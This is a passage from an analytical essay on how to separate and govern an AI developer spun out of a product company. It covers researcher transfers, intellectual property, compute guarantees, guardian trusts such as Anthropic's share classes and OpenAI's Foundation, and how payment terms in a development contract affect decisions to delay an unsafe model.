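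In Britain, when part of a business moves to a new owner, its employees normally transfer automatically on their existing terms, although they can refuse. In the United States, the developer has to offer each person a job. The agreement must also waive non-compete clauses for everyone who moves, along with any non-solicitation clause that would stop the developer from recruiting them. The product company may reasonably ask the developer not to recruit the remaining 20 for a year or two.

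If the 80 researchers each have $1.5 million of unvested shares in the product company, together they stand to lose $120 million. The developer can't easily replace that in cash, because it has only $200 million a year left after paying for computing. It could instead give them its own shares, which would amount to a tenth of the company at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Or the product company could let their old shares continue to vest. That would cost the developer nothing, but it would give its researchers a $120 million interest in their customer's sales.

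Researchers could be reluctant to delay a model whether they hold shares in the customer or in the developer. The customer's shares gain value when its products sell, and the developer's when it wins contracts and investment. The companies can at least avoid strengthening this incentive by letting shares vest with time served rather than with each model released.

**Existing intellectual property.** The product company could transfer ownership of its code, patents and research records to the developer and keep a licence to use them in its products. Or it could remain the owner and license them to the developer. Transferring ownership gives the developer more independence. But if the developer later went bankrupt or sold itself to a competitor, the product company's past research would be among the developer's assets.

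A licence avoids that danger but gives the product company a way to shut the developer down. If it can cancel the licence over a missed delivery date, it can threaten to do so whenever the developer wants more time for safety tests. One compromise is a permanent licence that the product company can't cancel, with money as the only remedy for ordinary breaches. If the companies choose assignment, they could agree that the property returns to the product company in a bankruptcy, but it should not return merely because a model is late.

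The development contract will decide who owns most of what the developer makes after the separation. The separation agreement must cover work that starts before the separation and finishes after it. For example, if a six-month training run costs $15 million a month and the separation takes effect after four months, the product company will have spent $60 million and the developer will spend the remaining $30 million. Each company will have a plausible claim to the model unless the agreement names its owner.

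A broad definition could cause a worse dispute later. The product company might ask to own anything "derived from" its existing models. Developers use older models to write code, produce training data and check the answers of newer ones, so almost every future model might count as derived from an old one, and the developer would own very little. The claim seems reasonable for models that start from the old weights, and a narrower rule would cover only those, perhaps only for a fixed period.

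Weights are easy to copy, so both companies can have the existing model. The product company then has something to sell during a dispute and is less dependent on the next model arriving on time. The disadvantage is that the developer can't withdraw the old model if it discovers a new danger in it. It can only warn the product company, unless the agreement gives it more power.

Customer data is harder to share. The product company collected it under its own privacy terms, which may not allow it to pass the data to a separate business. It could ask customers for permission, remove personal details, or let the developer's staff work on the data inside the product company's systems. The last option protects customers better but leaves the developer dependent on its former parent for access.

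Every additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target. On the day of the move, the product company should close the departing researchers' old accounts, and the two companies should agree on a list of the secrets the researchers may keep using. Otherwise, a later dispute could lead to a lawsuit over what someone had on a laptop. Such suits are hard to win against the new employer. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's claim against OpenAI over a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to steal trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

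**Transitional computing.** The researchers use $25 million of computing a month on the product company's systems and will need them until they can move to others. If the product company can withdraw the systems at 30 days' notice, it can stop any training run and effectively overrule the developer's board. A two-year guarantee would cover $600 million of computing and give the developer time to find another supplier. The product company should still be able to cut off service for non-payment or a serious security failure, but not for a late delivery.

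The guarantee also has to reserve particular machines, because otherwise the product company will be tempted to serve its own customers first when chips are scarce. Whoever runs the machines may be able to see what the developer is training, including work for competitors, so the agreement should limit who can see that work.

If the product company supplies $300 million of computing a year and deducts it from the $500 million fee it owes the developer, the developer receives only $200 million in cash. To pay a new supplier, the developer will need the other $300 million in cash too. The agreement should entitle it to the full fee in cash from the day it leaves the product company's systems, because otherwise it couldn't afford to switch even if the contract allowed it.

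All five parts should take effect on the same day. Otherwise, researchers could move before the licence gives them the right to use their earlier code, or before the computing agreement gives them computers to run it on.

### When one person leads both companies

A careful transfer will achieve little if the same person runs both companies afterwards. Suppose that the invented company's chief executive also becomes head of the developer, and owns 2 per cent of the product company and 30 per cent of the developer. If she raised the contract price that the product company pays the developer by $50 million a year, her share of the cost would be $1 million and her share of the gain would be $15 million. She would also decide which company got the best researchers. If the developer's safety staff wanted to hold back a model, she would weigh the danger against the product company's lost sales,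 just as she did before the separation.

The *corporate opportunity doctrine* addresses part of this problem by barring directors and senior executives from taking for themselves a business opportunity that properly belongs to their company. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), a leading Delaware case, the president of a candy company acquired most of Pepsi-Cola for himself and used the candy company's money and staff to build it up. The court made him hand over his Pepsi shares.

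Delaware judges consider whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it falls within the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it, and whether taking it put the executive in conflict with the company. They weigh these factors together, so the outcome of a case can be hard to predict.

Musk was running Tesla, which develops AI for cars and robots, when he founded xAI in 2023. The following year, a group of Tesla shareholders sued him and the board, accusing them of diverting talent and resources from Tesla to xAI, according to techyes' *Tesla shareholder lawsuit*, another reproduced *Verge* article. In the same month as the lawsuit, CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send xAI and his social network X thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Musk replied that the chips would have sat in a warehouse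 because Tesla had nowhere to install them. That may be true, but he was deciding on behalf of both Tesla, which gave up its place in the queue, and the companies that benefited.

How a court would apply the doctrine depends heavily on how it defines Tesla's business. If Tesla is an AI company, as Musk has often said, then founding another one looks like taking an opportunity that belonged to Tesla. If Tesla is a maker of cars and robots, a chatbot developer is further from its line of business. Musk and other directors have said that the shareholders are nitpicking about his conduct and should be grateful for Tesla's soaring returns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Tesla Move Sparks Delaware Debate on Lawsuit Jurisdiction*. Those returns don't settle the matter, because Tesla's shares might have risen further if it had owned xAI.

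The shareholders want, among other things, a court order forcing Musk to give up his stake in xAI, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla, Musk and the Delaware Courts*. So far, the courts have considered only where the case should be heard. The case is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. In April 2024, Tesla proposed moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas and adopting a bylaw that required such suits to go to Texas courts. Shareholders filed three suits in Delaware, the last on 13 June, a few hours before Tesla's shareholders approved the move, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse in Enforcing Texas Exclusive Forum* (2026).

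Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed all three on 13 April 2026, reasoning that Tesla's owners had voted to have these cases heard in Texas and that enforcing their decision was not unfair (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). Texas now allows companies to restrict derivative suits (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*, 2026), so the change of court could determine whether the claim is ever tested. The investors appealed, and in September 2026 they asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*, 2026).

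Meanwhile, Tesla has invested in xAI. It told shareholders in January 2026 that it had agreed to put in about $2 billion, shortly before xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The investment gives Tesla's shareholders part of any gain from xAI, and it helps both sides in the dispute. Musk can say that Tesla now shares in the opportunity, while the shareholders can say that Tesla evidently had the money and interest to pursue it from the start and has now had to pay for a small part of it.

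The invented company can avoid much of this argument by deciding in advance which business opportunities belong to whom. Delaware law lets a company give up its claim to specified kinds of business, so the product company could leave general-purpose models to the developer and keep applications for itself. This waiver would protect a shared chief executive from a claim that she had stolen the developer's business from the product company, but she would still gain 15 times as much from a higher contract price as she would lose. Directors with no stake in the developer should therefore negotiate the contract for the product company, and someone other than the shared chief executive should decide whether a model is ready.

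## Deciding who controls the new developer

Whoever decides that a model is ready answers to a board, and the board answers to the people who can elect and remove its directors, usually the shareholders. A developer with a safety mission can give some of the shareholders' power to a *mission guardian*, a person or body that holds power over a company to protect its purpose. Anthropic's guardian is a trust, and OpenAI's is a nonprofit foundation.

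### The available tools

Guardians usually get most of their power from a special share. A company can create a share that elects some of the directors but pays no dividend, so a guardian can choose those directors without buying a large part of the company. The guardian can't tell them how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company, but it can replace them.

Non-voting shares limit the power of other investors. The hypothetical product company could hold 30 per cent of its developer in non-voting shares. It would receive 30 per cent of any dividends but could not vote out a director for delaying its model. It could still put pressure on the developer, because it would be the developer's only customer and, at first, its only supplier of computing.

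A founders' share carries a fixed proportion of the votes, no matter how many other shares the company sells. This lets founders who care about safety raise money without losing control to investors, but it also prevents investors from removing founders who stop caring about safety.

A company can also give its guardian a veto over named decisions, such as selling the company, changing its purpose or transferring model weights. The guardian can use the veto even if the directors it chose turn against it. But the veto covers only the decisions that the charter's drafters foresaw and named, so a charter can be incomplete in the same way as a contract.

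Some developers also have a safety committee, usually a few directors who examine models before release. If the board gave the committee its power, a majority of the board can take that power back, just as managers can with an in-house team. A committee is more secure if its power comes from the charter or from a body outside the company.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic uses most of these tools and described them in the prospectus for its share offering, which it filed on 26 October 2026 and later amended. It completed the offering on 20 November at $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). The table follows the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which calls the structure "novel".

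| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
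| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company holds a single Class F share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

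The Class F share ends once fewer than three founders have remained at their company for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could still outvote every other shareholder.

The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. According to Financial Express, the revised prospectus credits each founder with 241 million to 245 million Class A shares, counting some options and other rights. At the offer price, that is about $20 billion each. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave them with about $4 billion each.

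The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be free of such interests. Its trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no shares in the company, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The other trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. The trustees elect their own successors.

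None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. On the blog thezvi, a close reading of the prospectus concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training can still ask good questions, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and many of those people work for Anthropic.

Class N shares let Anthropic raise money from its suppliers without giving them votes. Alongside the public offering, it sold about $26 billion of these shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). If one of these companies sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but the founders' 50.1 per cent stays the same.

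Suppliers can also influence directors, even though they cannot vote against them. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Directors who want to delay a model have to consider how the company will pay these bills.

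### Counting the votes on a delayed release

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees would have to act through the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

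The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and the founders in effect elect the other three through their 50.1 per cent share. If every director votes with whoever elected them, the board votes four to three to delay the model. The founders' share makes no difference at this stage, because shareholders don't vote on releases.

The trust needs all four of its directors to win a board vote, and it has not always had four. On 7 October 2026, before the offering, one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's other three directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The rest of the board was Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. If the two groups had opposed each other, the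 vote would have tied. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the casting vote, so Dario Amodei could have released the model over the objections of every director the trust had chosen.

One of the trust's four seats is also "trickier" than the rest, according to thezvi. If the special rules for that seat give anyone else influence over its director, the trust can rely on only three votes and could lose four to three.

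The trustees could replace a director who voted for release, but a company can release a model in a day, and the trustees had left one seat empty for about five months. Early warning of the danger would help them more. Before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The board also has a safety and risk committee. The trust had chosen Narasimhan and Liddell, who were the committee's members in October according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

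The trustees can also embarrass the company. They write a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the company plans to publish such a report every year. A trustee who resigned over a release would attract more attention than any commentary, but would leave the trust with one fewer member to oppose the next release.

### Counting the votes on the trust's powers

Suppose the founders lose that vote and decide to take away the trust's right to elect directors. Four founders could win an ordinary shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposed them. But Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a change to the charter before shareholders vote. It also gives a class of shares a separate vote on any change that would harm its rights. The trust elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so either the directors it elected or the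 trust itself could block the change.

However, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to thezvi. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

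Such a provision has a legitimate purpose, because without an override nobody could act if trustees who choose their own successors became incompetent or fell under someone's influence. But the founders and employees can also use the override when the trustees have just blocked something they want, which is when the trustees are most likely to need protection.

The override will probably end before the trust does, because Class E shares expire with the founders' share and the trust's share has no expiry date. Once the Class E shares expire, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. Public shareholders will then be able to elect directors without the founders outvoting them, but replacing all the directors they elect will take several years, and the trust will still choose a majority of the board.

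Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone not committed to its mission obtained the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, according to the Reuters report. Because courts defer so much to directors, those provisions would protect the mission much less than a friendly trust would.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales wrote about amoral drift in the context of takeovers. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 with a costly safety rule and would be worth $120 without it. Most shareholders would gladly give up the extra $20 a share to keep the rule, but a bidder who plans to abandon it offers them $110. Each small shareholder knows that one refusal won't stop the takeover, and that anyone who refuses will probably have to sell later at the same price. So they all accept, and the company drops a rule that most of them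 wanted to keep.

Anthropic's share structure prevents this. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. The directors are also freer to turn down a high bid than those of an ordinary company. In 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation that is up for sale does not have to get the highest reasonable price for its stock, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

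The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's argument about employees and suppliers is harder to answer. Anthropic's structure gives its employees a formal role in overruling the trust, and since the offering they have had more reason to care about the share price. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. A long delay to a major model during that year could cost all of them money just before they could sell.

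Giving more votes to employees who have pledged more shares to charity reduces this problem, since they won't keep the proceeds of those shares. But an employee who has pledged $10 million of shares to fight malaria may still oppose a delay because they think a higher share price would save lives.

There is also evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business because it refused to loosen its restrictions on military use. OpenAI abandoned the release of its latest model in September because of security concerns. Both companies gave up revenue, but OpenAI's decision may also have been good business, since a dangerous model could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

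Neither decision shows that a guardian changed the outcome, since there is no sign that the trust or the foundation had to overrule anyone. Anthropic also made its decision before it had public shareholders. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the offering to put increasing pressure on the governance structure. The prospectus gives some reason for concern because, on thezvi's reading, Anthropic downplayed both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to sound like a normal company to investors.

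### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's Class N shares do almost the opposite of Anthropic's. They belong to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and let it appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation also received ordinary shares worth about 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the rest. OpenAI can reduce the Foundation's 26 per cent by selling new shares, but the Foundation would keep its power to choose directors.

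The Foundation therefore has a financial interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics. If the Foundation still owned 26 per cent, its shares would be worth $325 billion. The Foundation has good charitable uses for that money, and it would have to consider how delaying a model might affect the value of its shares.

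The two boards also overlap heavily. In October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Sam Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation would have needed five votes to remove OpenAI Group's directors for recklessness, and at least four of those votes would have had to come from those same directors.

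The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk standards. It could therefore stop a model without asking OpenAI Group's board. The committee had four members when OpenAI made it independent of management in 2024, so three votes would have been enough. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a single model.

OpenAI Group's directors also have clearer instructions than Anthropic's. According to CNA, the company's 2025 charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two, so they could defend a decision to release a model as easily as a decision to delay it.

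To get around the committee, OpenAI's executives would have to persuade the Foundation's board to replace the committee's members or reduce its authority. That would take five of the eight directors' votes, and the seven directors who also sat on the commercial board would know what the delay was costing. The charter tells them to ignore that cost when they act for OpenAI Group, but they may not be able to.

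The other shareholders would find it much harder to take away the Foundation's right to choose directors. Even if they owned 74 per cent of the company, they would still need the Foundation's consent, because Delaware law would normally give Class N a separate vote. OpenAI's employees have no equivalent of Anthropic's Class E shares, though they showed in November 2023 that they could defeat a board without a formal vote. The Foundation's board could agree to weaken the Foundation's powers, subject to the undertakings OpenAI has given two state attorneys general.

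OpenAI's guardian is therefore harder for outsiders to overrule than Anthropic's and has more direct power to stop a model, but its members are much less separate from the company they oversee. Neither structure has gone through a public dispute in which the guardian blocked a valuable model and the company fought back. OpenAI has no public shareholders to satisfy, and it doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

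### The case against strong guardians

Critics who fear amoral drift think guardians are too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026) worry instead that guardians may ruin investors without making AI safer.

A guardian could ruin investors. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing if its shares become worthless, and they may sincerely believe that a model threatens millions of lives. If they act on that belief and are wrong, shareholders who cannot remove them will bear the losses. In an ordinary company, the prospect of losing money or their board seats discourages directors from drastic action on weak evidence.

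The investors' loss might also improve safety very little. If a guardian holds back a model for a year and a competitor releases an equally dangerous one after two months, the public gains two months at most. The delay might even reduce safety if customers move to a less careful competitor. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since thezvi reports that the company will not slow AI development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

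One answer is that investors knew the risk when they bought. The prospectus warned that Anthropic might make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and the shares opened at $111.50 after selling for $83. People who accept a disclosed risk at a price they consider fair have less reason to complain if it materialises.

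But investors may have paid that price because they expect the trust never to use its power. In that case, the strong demand supports the amoral drift argument at least as much as it counts against Fried and Reiter. We can't tell from the company's market value whether investors trust the guardian's judgement or don't take the guardian seriously.

Another answer is based on the record of companies whose founders kept control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Shielding managers from shareholders evidently doesn't have to hurt returns. But the founders in Ritter's sample mostly wanted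 their companies to become more valuable, and they owned a lot of stock. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen under trustees who own none and may have to choose safety over profit.

A delay can still be useful, because two months may be long enough to fix a flaw, warn the people whose systems are at risk or improve the model's safeguards. Its value depends on how close competitors are and on the source of the danger. A guardian can do far more about a defect in this particular model than about a dangerous capability that competitors will soon have too.

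Both criticisms can be true of the same guardian. It might let many small compromises pass because no single one seems worth a fight, then act drastically once it becomes alarmed. A guardian that can only dismiss directors is especially likely to behave this way because it has no moderate response. A power to delay one model for a limited time would be easier to use early and would do less damage if the guardian were mistaken.

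### A control design for the invented developer

The invented developer, with its 80 researchers and one customer, could combine parts of both structures. It would be a public benefit corporation with a seven-seat board. A trust with five paid trustees, none of whom owned shares in either company, would elect four directors. The researchers and the outside investors would each elect one, and the chief executive would have the last seat. The product company would hold non-voting shares and have no board seat, because a director it chose would learn about the developer's work for the product company's competitors.

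A three-member safety committee would review every model before release. Two members would be directors elected by the trust, and the third would be an outside specialist chosen by the trustees. The committee would get its power from the charter rather than from the board.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Hold a finished model for up to 90 days | Two of the three committee members |
| Hold it for longer | Four of the seven directors |
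| Sell the company or transfer weights outside existing agreements | Four directors and three of the five trustees |
| Change the trust's powers | Four directors, three trustees and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent | Three-quarters of shareholder votes, twice, at least a year apart |

The committee could immediately delay a model's release by two votes to one. The four directors elected by the trust could then extend the delay even if the other three objected. If one of the four disagreed, the delay would end after 90 days unless the trustees had replaced that director by then. The trustees would have 30 days to fill any empty seat. The chief executive would have no casting vote, and if the board tied, the model would remain unreleased until the directors reached a decision or the vacancy was filled.

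If the researchers and investors wanted to remove the trust because of that delay, they would have to vote to do so twice, a year apart. By the second vote, the disputed model would probably have been released or replaced, and shareholders could consider whether the trust was generally doing its job. The charter would have to authorise this procedure from the start and protect it from amendment by an ordinary vote.

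The 90-day limit also gives investors some protection. If the customer withheld its fee during the delay, the developer would lose one quarter's payment, or 5 per cent of the contract. The committee would have to give the board written reasons, name the test or repair that would end the delay, and explain what the delay would achieve if a competitor had already released a similar model. It would need the board's approval to start another 90-day delay for the same reason.

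None of this will work if the developer runs out of money during those three months without the fee. To cover computing, salaries and other costs, it needs a reserve of $125 million, which it could raise from outside investors before it starts work. Without the reserve, the four directors elected by the trust might vote to release a model they considered dangerous so that the company could pay its staff.

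The trustees also need their own source of technical advice. A budget of $5 million a year, 2.5 per cent of what the developer has left after paying for computing, would let them hire a few specialists to test models and question the researchers' conclusions. The charter should fix that sum and give the specialists access to unreleased models, because a board that wanted to avoid a difficult answer could otherwise cut their budget or keep a model from them.

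## Writing the development contract

The invented developer's directors can hold back a model, but the contract determines how much the developer loses by doing so. OpenAI and Microsoft have the best-documented contract of this kind, and they have rewritten it several times. Much of the detail comes from GeekWire, which read more than 200 court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case, so they are not a neutral record.

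Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The investment was in cash, but Sam Altman expected to spend most of it on computing, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). In return, Microsoft got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. The two companies signed a new agreement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and amended it on 27 April 2026. They published identical summaries each time (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

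| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |
| Licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until artificial general intelligence (AGI) | To 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | To 2030, under a cap, whatever the technology can do |
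| Cloud | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services but can choose other suppliers | Microsoft is the primary partner; OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |

Other developers have agreed to similar terms. The FTC staff report of January 2025 found that the cloud companies also received intellectual property and confidential technical and financial information from their partners. The staff warned that such contracts could make changing suppliers expensive for a developer.

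### Scope and deliverables

The two sides first have to agree on what the invented product company is buying. The product company would like a promise of results, such as a better model every year, so that it doesn't pay for nothing. But someone has to define "better", and the developer can train a model to do well on whatever tests the contract names. The developer would rather promise effort, in the form of 80 researchers and $300 million of computing a year. Effort is easier to check, but the product company could pay for five years of diligent work and get no usable model.

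A reasonable compromise is for the developer to promise the effort and at least one model a year for testing. The 20 researchers who stayed at the product company would then have 30 days to run tests that the developer hasn't seen.

New products can also make a careful definition obsolete. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but Azure had exclusive rights to any of these that were API products, which let other companies' software call a model directly. Four months later, OpenAI made Amazon the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft was concerned the plan to sell through Amazon might breach the contract. An agent platform is a finished product that depends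 on calls to a model, so Microsoft could plausibly have classified Frontier as an API product, and OpenAI as something else.

### Payment

Customers like to pay for results, but Holmström and Milgrom's work on performance pay suggests that a bonus for a model's capabilities would draw effort away from safety testing, which is harder to measure. Their 1991 theory also shows how large such a bonus should be. If a worker would do some of both tasks without a bonus, and leaving aside risk, the best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is

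*b* = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value to the payer of an extra unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces.

Suppose an hour of capability work is worth $100 to the customer, an hour of safety testing is worth $150, and each extra hour of capability work displaces half an hour of testing. The best bonus for capability work is then $25 an hour. If testing is worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero. The bonus should be smaller if the measurements are unreliable and the worker dislikes risk. But a customer that ignores harm to outsiders will undervalue testing and set the bonus too high.

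OpenAI's experience in 2022 fits the theory. Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in her notes that people inside the company cited $100 million of revenue more than any other goal that year. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see this to justify its next investment of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI hired more sales staff and expanded its corporate business. Most researchers must have known that Microsoft was measuring revenue, but GeekWire's account doesn't show whether safety work suffered.

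The invented company could pay its developer $500 million a year in fixed fees, or $300 million fixed plus $200 million if the year's model passes agreed capability tests by 31 December. Suppose the safety staff find a flaw in December that will take three months and $10 million to fix. Releasing the model with the flaw might lead to an accident costing the developer $400 million. The developer loses less by delaying if the chance of an accident, multiplied by $400 million, exceeds the cost of the delay.

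| Payment terms | Cost of the delay to the developer | Chance of an accident above which it should delay |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million fixed | $10 million | 2.5 per cent |
| $300 million fixed; $200 million lost if the model is late | $210 million | 52.5 per cent |
| $300 million fixed; $200 million paid whenever the model passes | $15 million, including interest at 10 per cent a year | 3.75 per cent |

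With a strict deadline, a developer that cares only about money would release a model that had an even chance of causing the accident. Most of the danger comes from the deadline, since a milestone payment that arrives late has little effect on the decision. Splitting the $200 million into four payments would also help. If a delay forfeited only one of them, the delay would cost the developer $60 million, and it would release the model only if the chance of the accident were below 15 per cent.

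Late payment can still leave the developer short of cash. The $300 million fixed fee would cover only its computing, so milestone payments would have to cover everything else, about $17 million a month. If those payments were late, the developer's $125 million reserve would cover these other costs for seven and a half months. The customer would also have a reason to dispute the test results, because it would keep $200 million if the model failed the tests.

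Fixed fees have the opposite weakness: the developer gets paid even if it works slowly. The customer can protect itself better with a right to leave than with a capability bonus. The payment terms could read roughly as follows:

1. The product company pays $125 million at the start of each quarter. No part of the fee depends on a capability score or a release date.
2. The fee stays the same while the developer's safety committee is holding a model, for up to 180 days in any year. After that, the product company may hold back $25 million a quarter, which it pays when the hold ends.
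3. If a model fails its acceptance tests for any other reason, the developer repairs it within the same fee.
4. The two companies decide on renewal a year before the contract ends.

The second term gives the developer some reason to finish a repair without making it forfeit anything. Renewal is harder to deal with, because in the fourth year the developer's only customer will decide whether to sign another $2.5 billion contract, which is worth much more than any milestone bonus. Finding other customers would reduce the pressure to win that renewal.

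### Exclusivity

An exclusive contract stops the customer's competitors from buying the same models. Microsoft had this protection for years, but OpenAI eventually needed more computing than Microsoft could supply. Six days after their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion infrastructure deal with Amazon. The following February, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. They ended it two months later.

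Microsoft may not have minded much. It had begun releasing its own models, and one analyst Foley quotes thought it was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. But its earlier exclusivity had become hard to keep once other companies were willing to supply and finance OpenAI.

Exclusivity is a problem for a safety mission because it keeps the developer dependent on one customer. If the invented developer found a second customer paying $250 million a year, the product company would provide two-thirds of its income instead of all of it. A narrower clause would bar sales only to the product company's direct competitors, and only for the first 12 months after each model's release. The second customer could also press for early releases, but the developer could better afford to lose either customer.

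### Existing and new intellectual property

The development contract should confirm what the separation agreement says about earlier work and cover everything the developer makes with the customer's money. If the developer owns the new models and licenses them to the customer, it can also improve them for others. The customer needs the licence to last long enough to protect the products it builds on those models.

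The October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft divided new work in a more complicated way. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products ran to 2032. The research category generally excluded model weights and architecture but included models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Lockwood, a commentator, found the distinction unclear.

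The distinction matters if OpenAI finishes a model but doesn't release it because it is dangerous. That model might count as research, and Microsoft might then have rights to it. The published terms don't show whether Microsoft could demand a copy of the weights. A contract that lets a developer withhold a model should therefore make clear that the developer can withhold it from the customer too.

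Customers can also learn enough from a licence to replace the developer. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to evaluate its products and lower their costs. The October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others, but limited how much computing power it could use if it drew on OpenAI's work. The limits were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they protected OpenAI only against a much larger effort than anyone had made.

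### The AGI clause

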